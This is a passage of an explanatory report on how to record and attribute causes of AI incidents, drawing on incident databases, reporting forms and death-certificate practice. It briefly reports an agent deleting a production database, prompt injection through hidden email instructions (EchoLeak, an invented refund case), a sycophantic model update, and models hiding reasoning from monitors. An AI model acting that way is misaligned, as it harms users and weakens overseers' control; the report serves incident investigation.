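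In later counts on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known failure is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, followed by "unsafe exposure or access", with 47. A generalization failure occurs when a system performs poorly in situations unlike those in its training data. "Unsafe exposure or access" comes close to describing a deployment choice, but the taxonomy covers only technical causes. An annotator could use the label to record that the PocketOS agent had dangerous access, but not who left the key where the agent could find it.

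An older scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had the same limitation. Its field for "causative factors within AI system" had three main options. A *specification* failure meant the system did not do what its designer or operator really wanted. A *robustness* failure meant unusual inputs or surroundings made it unsafe, and an *assurance* failure meant people could not adequately monitor or control it. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 45 incidents under specification, 35 under robustness, 16 under assurance and 22 as unknown or unclear. Two annotators classified every incident independently, but the field covered only factors within the system, so it could not record what users had done.

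### Labels for people and deployment

CSET's newer work includes people. Hoffmann studied more than 200 incidents and identified six "mechanisms of harm":

| Mechanism | What happens |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system that the developer did not intend for it |
| Attack | Someone interferes with the system, and its behaviour then does harm |
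| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions or gives biased results |
| Failure of human oversight | A person who should have caught a problem does not |
| Integration harm | A system that works as intended does harm in the setting where someone has put it |

Integration harm is the most useful addition because it covers deployment choices that involve no malfunction. Starbucks used a scheduling program to match staff to the expected number of customers. The program did this, so an investigator looking only for a defect in it would find none, but employees' hours varied widely from week to week and they often learned of their shifts at short notice.

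An incident can have several mechanisms, but the scheme has no way to put them in order. In one of Hoffmann's cases, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a British visa. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, and ETS still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations.

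Hoffmann uses the case to illustrate a failure of human oversight, which is fair, since a 97% rate should have alarmed the reviewers. But the errors they missed were ones the software had already made, and the harm came only when the government acted on their list. A certifier could write this as a chain, with the cancelled visa on the top line and the false flag near the bottom. If an annotator instead ticks both "AI failure" and "failure of human oversight", a reader can't tell which led to which.

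CSET traces what it calls the "chain of harm", the events between a system's deployment and the harm, to decide whether an event belongs in the study. The published totals, however, count only mechanisms. The chain also leaves out anything before deployment, such as a decision to train the model on poor data.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has the simplest scheme, with three questions about cause. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines them:

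- *Entity*: was the main cause an AI, a human or something else?
- *Intent*: was the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal, or an unexpected one?
- *Timing*: did the risk arise before or after deployment?

MIT developed these fields for classifying risks described in research papers, and they fit actual events less well. The entity is "AI" if the risk comes from the system's own decisions or actions, "such as generating harmful content". It is "human" if the risk comes from human actions, such as choosing poor training data or using the system improperly. When a scammer has an AI generate a fake video, both descriptions apply, and the classifier must pick one. At PocketOS the agent took the harmful action, so the label "AI" fits the definition, but it leaves out the stray key and Railway's interface.

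### What the reporting forms ask

These schemes are for people who classify events from the outside. The forms companies fill in could be more informative, because companies have the logs and know how they set up their systems.

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has tick boxes for the kind of harm but none for the cause. The provider describes what went wrong, the effects and the "likely causality" in its own words, and in the final report adds its evaluation of "possible root causes /causative factors". It could give a full causal chain there, but the form has no "due to" lines to discourage it from writing only "software error", the sort of ill-defined cause that WHO warns doctors about.

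The form for general-purpose models is more demanding. Its fields follow the EU's code of practice for such models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Under the code, the provider describes the chain of events that led, directly or indirectly, to the incident. No other record considered here explicitly requires such a chain. The provider also gives a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

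In 2025 the OECD published a reporting framework that it hopes governments will use as a shared standard. The framework separates AI systems that directly caused a harm from those that were a contributing factor, and it has options for over-reliance on the system, misuse and human error. The first distinction is close to the one between Part 1 and Part 2 of a death certificate. But the options are still labels, and the form would need another line to show how they connect. For example, if a nurse trusts a wrong dose from a chatbot, "over-reliance" and "direct cause" could both be true.

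The AI Incident Database's own entry has fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the implicated systems, but none for the cause. The editor also writes a description of about 500 characters, which has to cover the event, the harm and how the AI was implicated. Editors still have to compare causes, because Atherton and McGregor tell them to treat a new event as a "variant" of an earlier one only if the two have substantially similar "causative factors".

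| Record | What it asks about cause | What the answer can hold |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database's basic entry | How the AI was implicated | A sentence or two |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Which technical failures contributed | Several labels with evidence and confidence, in no order |
| CSET's six mechanisms | How the harm came about | One or more labels, in no order |
| MIT's three fields | Main entity, intent and timing | One label for each question |
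| OECD's reporting framework | Direct cause or contributing factor, and the human part | Labels that separate causes from contributing factors |
| EU form for high-risk systems | Likely causality and root causes | Free text, which may or may not contain a chain |
| EU form for general-purpose models | Chain of events and root-cause analysis | A chain, in the provider's words |

A death certificate records the chain of causes in the doctor's words, along with codes that let statisticians count deaths by cause. The European incident forms collect a written account from the company but have no codes for causes. The public databases have such codes, but their editors can apply them only to journalists' accounts. The forms and the databases also cover different events, and companies send their reports to a regulator, so an editor at the AI Incident Database cannot simply look them up.

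### What the counts show

MIT's figures cover the most incidents. The AI Incident Database's page on the MIT fields gives totals for 988 of them:

| Field | Result |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | Post-deployment 958, pre-deployment 22, other 8 |

In more recent figures from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which cover the full database, about half of the incidents are classified as intentional and still only 2% as pre-deployment.

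The 2% figure mostly shows when the harm occurred, so it is not evidence that developers make few mistakes before release. A system normally has to be in use before it can harm anyone, so almost any incident will look post-deployment, even if a flaw from training caused it. Doctors avoid this confusion by recording a separate time of onset for each condition on a death certificate.

Oddly, the first two rows of the table also imply that at least 127 intentional incidents have an AI as their main cause, since 416 incidents are intentional but only 289 have a human or "other" entity. Some may involve systems that their makers designed to deceive or discriminate. Others are probably scams and fake videos, in which a person acted intentionally and used AI to produce the content. Reading "AI: 699" as the number of incidents caused by model flaws would be a serious mistake, because many of those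 models may have done exactly what a user asked.

CSET's older scheme classed 72 of its 100 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and only four as "deliberate or expected". These results differ greatly from MIT's, partly because the two organisations asked different questions about intent. CSET asked whether the system had behaved more or less as someone responsible for it expected, while MIT asks whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. The incidents have also changed. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline*, reports involving systems that generate video, voices or images have risen sharply since 2022 and now make up about half of the total. The share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that MIT's classifier attributed to humans.

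Hoffmann also took a random sample of 200 incidents from the database. AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. In another 48, nearly a quarter of the sample, someone had clearly meant harm, but Hoffmann could not determine whether a user had misused an ordinary model or a developer had built one to do harm. The two call for different remedies, since a ban on "nudify" apps would not stop people from misusing a general image generator.

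Hoffmann concluded that most incidents were unintentional, while MIT puts the share at about half. These findings are not far apart, but one of Hoffmann's rules affects the comparison. When it was unclear whether a developer or deployer had meant harm or merely disregarded it, Hoffmann assumed the harm was unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. A language model assigned MIT's labels from the reports, and MIT advises treating the patterns as indicative.

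### What press coverage does to the counts

All these figures come from the same source, which is mostly news stories. Hoffmann warns that it over-represents events that attract attention or fit a current debate, and probably under-represents integration harm. Atherton and McGregor expect it to contain too many incidents from rich countries, famous companies and the English-language press, and too few from inside private organisations or from routine administration.

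Relying on news reports affects the apparent causes of incidents as well as their total. Suppose that AI-generated scams cheat 1,000 people in a year and a faulty algorithm wrongly cuts the benefits of another 1,000. If journalists report 10% of the scams and 1% of the benefit cuts, the database will contain 100 scams and 10 cuts. About 91% of its incidents will be intentional, although the true share is half. If journalists then lose interest in scams, the intentional share will fall even if criminals run as many scams as before.

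The rise in intentional incidents since 2021 could therefore have three causes: more misuse, more interest in misuse, or less interest in ordinary failures. More misuse is very plausible, because image and voice generators have become much cheaper and better. But nobody can tell from the database how much of the rise it explains, because the number of unreported incidents of each kind is unknown.

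News reports can be a good source for events that are easy to notice, as they were for killings by American police. But when an algorithm turns down a loan application, even the applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved. If a journalist does find the story, the company usually doesn't disclose the technical cause, which is why a large share of the labels in Pittaras and McGregor's first batch are only "potential".

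### Who answers for the harm

News reports are better evidence of how companies and governments react to an incident than of its technical cause. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) accepts that the AI Incident Database is a poor source for learning about technical failures, and instead analyses 962 incidents and 4,743 reports to examine what happened afterwards. Having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended heavily on who had built the technology, who had been harmed and how badly.

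Responsibility in this sense is a poor guide to cause. A large company may respond to an incident because the victims are sympathetic or the story is embarrassing, while a small company may ignore harm that its product plainly caused. Inferring causes from apologies and lawsuits would overcount the incidents caused by companies that the public watches closely.

The database's fields for developers and deployers have a similar problem. CSET's older scheme listed the "party responsible" for each system, defined as whoever had operational control of it, and Google was listed most often, in 19 of the 100 incidents. That count may reflect how many products Google runs, and how often journalists write about them, more than how safe they are. Atherton and McGregor caution against reading such counts as a measure of culpability.

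The Commission's form for high-risk systems states that submitting a report is not a conclusion that the system failed or that it "caused or contributed to" the incident. This should make companies more willing to report, as should NHTSA's order, which lets them report without admitting a cause. But the Commission's form also asks for the company's view of the root causes, and a lawyer who reads the draft before it is submitted may well advise the company to write as little as possible.

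## Gathering the evidence and deciding who states the cause

Companies with a stake in how others explain an AI incident usually hold the best evidence about it, while people without a stake often have only news reports. Anyone who wants a reliable account of the cause has to decide what evidence to collect and who should judge it.

### Evidence that separates the possible causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to investigate incidents involving agents such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database, and sorts their causes into three groups. *System factors* come from how a company built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions (the *system prompt*) and its *scaffolding*, the ordinary software that connects the model to users and tools. *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, such as a vague request or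 excessive permissions. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in how the agent handles its inputs, such as overlooking a warning. Of the three groups, these errors are closest to the harm. Calling them cognitive does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

These groups do not correspond exactly to model flaws, deployment choices and misuse. A system factor that comes from training is a model flaw, but one that comes from a badly written system prompt is closer to a deployment choice. An investigator therefore has to work from individual pieces of evidence. Most of the rows below come from Ezell and colleagues' list, and the last two draw on Sidhu and colleagues, who add records from the organisation.

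| Evidence | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| User's prompts | Did the user ask for the harmful act, or give an unclear instruction? |
| System prompt | Did the company tell the agent to behave this way? |
| Web pages, emails and files the agent read | Did someone plant an instruction in them, or were they wrong? |
| The agent's reasoning and actions, in order | What did it overlook, misread or choose before the harm? |
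| Scaffolding logs | Did a filter fail, or did an error message never reach the model? |
| System documentation and change logs | Did a recent change to the training or software introduce the problem? |
| Exact version and settings, with access to the model | Does the failure happen again under the same conditions? |
| Tool permissions and credentials | What was the agent able to do, and how did it get that access? |
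| State of the tool before and after, with any errors | Did the tool malfunction, and what did the agent change? |
| Records of design decisions and approvals | Who chose this set-up, and what safeguards did they rely on? |
| Earlier complaints, alerts and risk assessments | Did anyone know of the danger? |

One piece of evidence can be misleading without the others. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone who saw only the conversations might have blamed the training data, but xAI said the cause was a change to the system prompt.

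OpenAI describes a security test in which a model attacked a real website after the testers had told it that its target was simulated and that it had no internet access. The testers had connected the test to the internet by mistake, and the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. An investigator who had only the log of the model's actions would see what looks like a model flaw, so they would also need the instructions and the network settings. They would still have to ask whether the model should have noticed that the site was real.

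An agent's written reasoning is among the most useful items, because Ezell and colleagues count it as evidence for all three groups of causes. It is better evidence than the explanation the PocketOS agent gave afterwards, since the agent writes it before acting. But it does not always reflect how a model arrived at its action, and penalising suspicious reasoning in training can teach models to hide it. Logs can also have gaps, so a clean log is weak evidence that nothing happened. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

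Evidence may also be deleted before anyone investigates. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed with some customers to store nothing. An investigator who hears of an incident after six weeks may find the prompts deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep full logs for a default period, extend that period after an incident, and keep logs longer where agents do risky work such as handling money. The logs contain private information, so a company could publish a redacted version and show the full one only to investigators.

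Even a company with all the evidence may not be sure of the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering. The company could examine the model, the training data and every change it had made, but it concluded only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

### What news reports can and cannot establish

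Journalists can often establish that a harm occurred, who suffered it, which product was involved and what the company admitted, but they rarely get the logs or the permissions. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how this affects the database's editors, who then had more than 750 incidents. Some facts are known to a company but unavailable to the editors. Others are "unattainable", because nobody recorded them or because they concern what would have happened without the AI.

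The editors often cannot tell one failure from another. They have separate entries for a Tesla that braked unexpectedly and one that misread a road signal, but only one entry for a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes, because the reports gave no technical details to tell the crashes apart. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process, so editors cannot say which of the harms came after that.

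Public information may not be enough to establish the full cause of an AI incident. Researchers found a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that let an attacker make the assistant reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could establish from public documents that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for a request from the user or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft would need different training to correct each of these flaws.

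Mandatory reporting would give investigators more evidence, but Paeth and colleagues still expect gaps, because a company may log too little and someone may destroy or corrupt the logs.

### Verbal autopsy

Health researchers use a method called *verbal autopsy* when their evidence is just as thin. In countries where many people die at home without seeing a doctor, trained interviewers visit the family, usually weeks or months later, and ask standard questions about the final illness, such as whether the person had a fever and how long it lasted. A doctor or a computer program then infers the most likely cause of death. WHO publishes a standard questionnaire for these interviews.

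Researchers trust the results more for populations than for individuals, because some of the errors cancel out. Suppose that 100 people die of tuberculosis and 100 of lung cancer, both of which can cause a long cough and weight loss. If the method attributes 30 of the tuberculosis deaths to cancer and 30 of the cancer deaths to tuberculosis, both totals are still 100, although 60 of the 200 families would get the wrong answer. If it attributes 30 tuberculosis deaths to cancer but only 10 cancer deaths to tuberculosis, it counts 80 deaths from tuberculosis and 120 from cancer.

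Researchers can measure such errors by interviewing the families of people who died in hospital and whose cause of death is well established. The Population Health Metrics Research Consortium collected more than 12,000 verbal autopsies of this kind in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania. A statistician who knows how often a method confuses two diseases can correct the totals, at least if the errors are similar for deaths outside hospital.

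AI incident databases built from news reports, like verbal autopsies, rely on what non-specialists noticed. But a verbal autopsy programme can try to cover every death in a district, or a random sample, while journalists cover what interests them. The databases also lack a large set of incidents with well-established causes to test their labels against. Their editors could start to build one from incidents later investigated with full logs. Annotators would label each incident using only the early news reports, and the editors would compare those labels with the investigators' findings. Until they do, the totals in these databases deserve less trust than those from a good verbal autopsy study.

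### Five possible certifiers

A doctor who certifies a patient's death usually knows the case best but may also have made a mistake in the patient's care. AI companies face a stronger version of this conflict of interest, because the cause they state for an incident can lose them customers or lawsuits.

| Possible certifier | Access to evidence | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training and its change logs, but often not the deployer's decisions | Wants to fix faults, but gains if the user or deployer gets the blame |
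| Deployer | Its own prompts, permissions and decisions, but little about the model | Gains if the model gets the blame |
| Independent investigator | Whatever the companies grant or the law requires | No direct stake, but may need the companies' goodwill for future access |
| Regulator | Records that it has the power to demand | May want to justify a penalty, or to play down its own inaction |
| Database editor | Mostly news reports and other public documents | Little commercial interest, but relies on the accounts of people who have one |

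Ezell and colleagues note that developers mostly keep their analyses private, so no outsider checks them, and that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse an incident in depth. No candidate for stating the cause has both full access to the evidence and complete independence.

American death investigation provides some evidence of how much an investigator's independence matters. Some places use a medical examiner, an appointed doctor who usually has training in forensic pathology. Others use a coroner, who is usually elected and in many states need not be a doctor. *The Role of Medicolegal Systems in Producing Geographic Variation in Suicide Rates* (Klugman, Condran and Wray, 2013) found slightly lower official suicide rates in places with elected coroners than in places with appointed officials. Pressure on coroners is a plausible explanation, because families often dislike a finding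 of suicide, and they vote.

In San Joaquin County, California, where the sheriff was also the coroner, two forensic pathologists resigned in 2017. One of them, Bennet Omalu, accused the sheriff of interfering in investigations to protect police officers, and the sheriff denied it. In 2018 the county voted to set up a separate medical examiner's office. The accusation mattered outside the county too, because official statistics miss many police killings.

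Medical examiners face pressure too. A 2013 position paper from the National Association of Medical Examiners reported a survey in which more than 70% of respondents had come under pressure over their findings. Appointing a qualified doctor helps with competence, but whoever appoints an official can often dismiss them. The official therefore also needs job security and the right to publish their findings.

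Since September 2024, England and Wales have required a second doctor, who did not treat the patient, to review the proposed cause of any death that a coroner does not investigate. AI incidents could be handled similarly. The developer and deployer would each state the causes for which they hold the evidence, and an outsider would review their statements. An independent investigator would take over if someone died, the harm was otherwise severe, or the companies disagreed. As with deaths, someone else should then assign codes to the causes.

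### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two leading developers let outsiders work inside their offices, mainly to assess risks, although outsiders had already investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. The terms of their work still show how much access and freedom an independent certifier might get.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

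This is a change from earlier terms. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report (2026) on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in it that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions.

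Redactions can still prevent readers from checking an assessor's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, so readers at least know that they cannot check the reasoning.

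In November, OpenAI announced its own programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week study. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce takes no payment and may report which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. If an incident investigator worked under the same terms, the public might never learn why an internal model had caused harm.

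Critics told NPR that the assessors' access fell far short of the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

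These limits would make it especially hard to identify deployment choices as causes. Evidence that someone raised a warning, or switched off a safeguard to meet a deadline, is often in messages between colleagues. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An investigator who can test the model but cannot read the messages is likely to find model flaws, because those are the only causes that testing the model can reveal.

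### Recording doubt and correcting the record

Some uncertainty will remain whoever investigates, and the record should show where it lies. One way is to give every causal link one of three labels:

- *Known*: direct evidence, such as a log or a setting, establishes the link, and no serious alternative fits.
- *Probable*: the evidence favours the link over the alternatives.
- *Possible*: the link fits the evidence, but so do other explanations.

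In the PocketOS incident, it is known that Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The agent probably never checked what the command would destroy, but the evidence for this is largely its own later explanation. It is merely possible that a particular feature of its training led it to guess.

Each link has its own label because doubts add up along a chain. If each of three links has an 80% chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A chain of "probable" links may be about as likely to be wrong as right. The coder should keep the labels so that users of the data can count only the known links, or see how much the totals depend on the others.

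The certifier should write "pending", with a date for the next review, while the investigation is still going on, and "undetermined" if it ends without an answer. Any published table needs a separate row for each. Otherwise these cases may be counted under a default cause, as when WHO's rules class a death pending investigation as an accident.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend that the body receiving reports give each incident a number, which links the initial report to the follow-up and final ones, and that it timestamp each report automatically. An invented case, in which a shop's AI agent pays refunds to the wrong people, shows how the entries might develop:

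| Date | Entry | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The agent paid 400 false refunds (known). Cause pending, review by 3 April. | Payment records |
| 20 March | A customer's email contained a hidden instruction to pay them (known), and the agent followed it (probable). | The email |
| 14 May | The agent followed the instruction (known). The shop had switched off the email filter in February, which let the message through (known). | The agent's full log and the shop's change log |

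The entry of 20 March is accurate, but a reader who saw only that version would blame the attacker and the model and miss the shop's decision. The register should publish each amendment with its date and reason, and keep the old versions so that people can reproduce earlier counts. Somebody also has to be responsible for the reviews. Hardly any of the New York residents had ever corrected a death certificate, so a register that relies on certifiers to remember to update their entries will probably leave many first guesses uncorrected.

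## Writing the chain of causes and testing each link

Once the evidence is collected, the certifier has to write down what led to what. The death certificate is a good model, but its single column of "due to" lines needs a change to fit incidents such as the one at PocketOS, where separate causes acted together. The certifier also has to test each link, because researchers have studied the failures of AI agents for only a few years, whereas doctors have long known, for example, that a broken hip can lead to pneumonia.

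### A wrong dose, line by line

Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to turn doctors' prescriptions into doses for nurses to give. The developer's instructions limit it to routine doses for adults. A pharmacist used to check every routine dose, but the clinic's managers ended the check to save staff time.

A doctor prescribes 5 milligrams of a liquid painkiller that contains 10 milligrams per millilitre, so the nurse should give half a millilitre. The assistant confuses the units and recommends 5 millilitres, ten times the prescribed dose. The nurse gives that amount. The patient stops breathing and spends two days in intensive care.

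The certifier can record this in five steps:

1. State the harm, including who suffered it and when. "The assistant recommended the wrong dose" is not a harm, because a wrong recommendation hurts nobody until someone acts on it.
2. Write what directly led to the harm, then keep asking "due to what?"
3. If two causes had to act together, enter both at the same level and trace each one back separately.
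4. Stop at a point set in advance, and write down why the chain ends there.
5. List contributing factors outside the chain.

Each entry also needs the date on which it began and a label of known, probable or possible.

| Line | Entry | Began | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Patient stopped breathing; two days in intensive care | 4 June | Known |
| a | Nurse gave ten times the prescribed dose | 4 June | Known |
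| b1 (a due to) | Assistant confused milligrams with millilitres | 4 June | Known |
| b2 (and to) | No pharmacist checked the dose | 4 June | Known |
| c1 (b1 due to) | Developer trained the model on few examples of liquid medicines | Before release | Possible |
| c2 (b2 due to) | Managers ended the check to save staff time | 2 March | Known |
| Contributing factor | Patient's kidney disease, which slowed recovery | Years earlier | Probable |

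The hardest step is deciding where to stop. A doctor can work back to the time when the patient was nearly healthy, but an AI incident has no such natural beginning. The managers wanted to save staff time because the budget was tight, and the tight budget had earlier causes too.

A workable rule is to trace the chain back to the earliest decision by a developer, deployer or user that the evidence supports and that someone could make differently next time. Other rules are possible, but all contributors to a register have to use the same one. If one investigator stops at the confused units and another at the managers' decision, they will report different underlying causes for identical incidents. When the evidence runs out early, the certifier should write "evidence ends here" so that nobody mistakes the last entry for the start of the chain.

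### Questions for finding missing links

An investigator who asks only "due to what?" may quickly run out of ideas. The three groups of causes from Ezell and colleagues can serve as a list of places to look.

| Group | Where to look | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback | Was the material false, poisoned or thin on this subject? Did human raters reward the wrong thing, such as agreeable answers? |
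| | Learning method | Did training reinforce a bad habit, or make the model forget something important? |
| | System prompt | Did it omit something the agent needed, or encourage the behaviour? |
| | Scaffolding | Did the connecting software break, or was its design too weak? |
| Contextual factors | Task | Was the request vague, or in conflict with other instructions? |
| | Tools | Was a tool broken, unavailable or open to attack? |
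| | Information | Was it missing, outdated, false or planted by an attacker? |
| Cognitive errors | Observation | What did the agent overlook? |
| | Understanding | What did it misread or wrongly assume? |
| | Decision | Did it pursue the wrong goal, or fail to consider an alternative? |
| | Action | Did it carry out the plan badly, or ignore an error message? |

Cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors, so an investigator who finds one should keep going.

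It also helps to distinguish between kinds of cognitive error. Ezell and colleagues imagine an agent that adds card payments to a website. The agent might overlook existing code, fail to understand that subscribers need to be billed every month, choose to build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. "Faulty payment page" would cover all four errors, but a developer would fix each one differently.

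Some factors fit more than one group. A reward function, the formula that scores an agent during training, is part of the system, but it also expresses the goal of the task. The framework's advice is to put such a factor wherever it best helps to find a remedy. This works for a list of prompts but not for statistics, where two people must put the same factor in the same category.

More seriously, none of the list's headings covers a decision such as ending the pharmacist's check. Aviation investigators use a four-level scheme, which Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, and two of its levels are unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Anyone who uses the AI list should add those two, or the chain will tend to end with a cause in the software.

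### Would the harm have happened anyway?

A factor passes the usual test for a link, the but-for test, if the harm would not have occurred without it. The assistant's confusion of the units passes because the patient would otherwise have received the right dose. The end of the pharmacist's dose checks also passes, because those checks would probably have caught a tenfold error. Without the kidney disease, the patient would still have stopped breathing but might have recovered sooner, so the disease is a contributing factor.

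The answer depends on what the investigator imagines in place of the factor. "Without the assistant" could mean a nurse who works out doses by hand and makes mistakes too, or an assistant that gets the units right. It is best to compare what happened with what would have happened after a specific change that somebody could have made, and to write that change down.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose another patient receives two drugs in the same minute. The assistant confused the units for one, and a nurse misread the label on the other, so each dose alone was enough to kill. The patient would still have died if only one of the errors had been made. By the but-for test, then, neither error caused the death, which is absurd.

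One possible fix is to describe the harm more exactly, as a death from that particular mixture of drugs. Each error then passes the test, but so does almost anything else that changed the details, such as the flavouring in the syrup.

The American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better repair in the 1980s, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his *NESS test*, a factor is a cause if it was a **n**ecessary **e**lement of a **s**ufficient **s**et of conditions that were actually present. The investigator applies it in three steps:

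1. List the conditions that were present.
2. Find a set of them that was enough to produce the harm.
3. Check whether the set would still be enough without the factor in question.

For the first drug, one such set is the assistant's wrong figure, the missing check and the nurse who followed the recommendation. Together these were enough to kill the patient, but they would not have been without the wrong figure, so the wrong figure was a cause. By the same reasoning, the misread label was a cause, with its own set. Each set must leave out the other overdose, which would otherwise hide the effect of the one being tested.

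The NESS test also handles a cause that comes too late. If one drug stopped the patient's heart after five minutes and the other would have taken an hour, only the fast one killed the patient. The slow drug could kill only if the patient was still alive after an hour, and that condition was not met.

An AI model can produce different outputs from the same input, a difficulty Wright did not have to consider. If the assistant confuses the units in only 30 of 100 identical runs, the recorded conditions were not strictly "sufficient" for the mistake. Investigators can still test a possible cause by changing one factor, running the model many times, and comparing the failure rates. If a prompt that spells out the units cuts the failures from 30 in 100 to 2 in 100, it would prevent about 28 of every 30 such mistakes. The vague prompt is therefore a probable cause of this mistake, though nobody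 can be certain about a single run.

### Why the shares add up to 200%

The same reasoning applies to a group of incidents. Suppose the clinic's assistant was involved in 100 cases of harm, and investigators found three factors behind them:

- **M**: the model confused units.
- **D**: the clinic had removed the pharmacist's check.
- **U**: the user broke the instructions.

Each harm needed two of the three.

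| Harms | Needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | M and D | The model confused the units of a routine adult dose, and no pharmacist checked it |
| 25 | M and U | A nurse used the assistant in an emergency, and the model confused the units; pharmacists had never checked emergency doses |
| 15 | D and U | A nurse used the assistant for a child, the model correctly worked out an adult dose, and no pharmacist checked it |

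Correcting the model would have prevented 60 + 25 = 85 harms. Restoring the check would have prevented 60 + 15 = 75, and making users follow the instructions would have prevented 25 + 15 = 40. These three figures add up to 200 because each harm had two necessary causes and is counted twice.

The arithmetic is correct. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman explained why in 1976 by treating each way of falling ill as a set of *component causes* that produces the illness only when all of them are present. Removing any one prevents the illness. A standard example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the brain only if a person has the faulty genes and also eats a normal amount of phenylalanine, which is found in most protein. The genes and the diet each account for all of the damage.

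"The model caused 85% of the harms" and "the clinic's decision caused 75%" are therefore both true, and neither means that other causes were responsible for only the rest. Adding up the harms that each remedy would prevent on its own would count some harms more than once. Once the developer has corrected the model, only 15 harms remain, so restoring the check would prevent 15 more, not 75. Any two of the three remedies would prevent all 100.

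The shares also depend on circumstances. If the clinic restores the check and changes nothing else, 25 harms remain, and none of them would occur without the model flaw. The model's share rises from 85% to 100%, although the model is unchanged and the number of harms has fallen by three-quarters.

Splitting each harm equally between its two causes makes the shares total 100%, with 42.5% for the model, 37.5% for the clinic and 20% for users. These figures are useful for a pie chart, but a developer who used them to forecast the effect of fixing the model would expect to prevent 42.5 harms instead of 85.

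### Harm, source and mode

A full chain takes time to write, and a shorter format will suit some registers better. WHO has one for patients harmed by health care, whether or not they die. The coder records the harm, its source (a drug, procedure, device or something else) and the *mode*, which is how the source caused the harm. All but the last of these examples come from WHO.

| Case | Harm | Source | Mode |
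|---|---|---|---|
| Patient received three times the usual dose of a diabetes drug | Low blood sugar | Diabetes drug | Overdose |
| Patient took a malaria drug at the correct dose | Hallucinations | Malaria drug | Harm despite correct use |
| Site of a hip operation bled heavily the next day | Bleeding | Operation | Unspecified |
| Patient fell out of a hospital bed | Broken hip | Other health care cause | Fall |
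| Clinic patient received ten times the prescribed painkiller | Stopped breathing | AI dosing assistant | Dose in the wrong unit |

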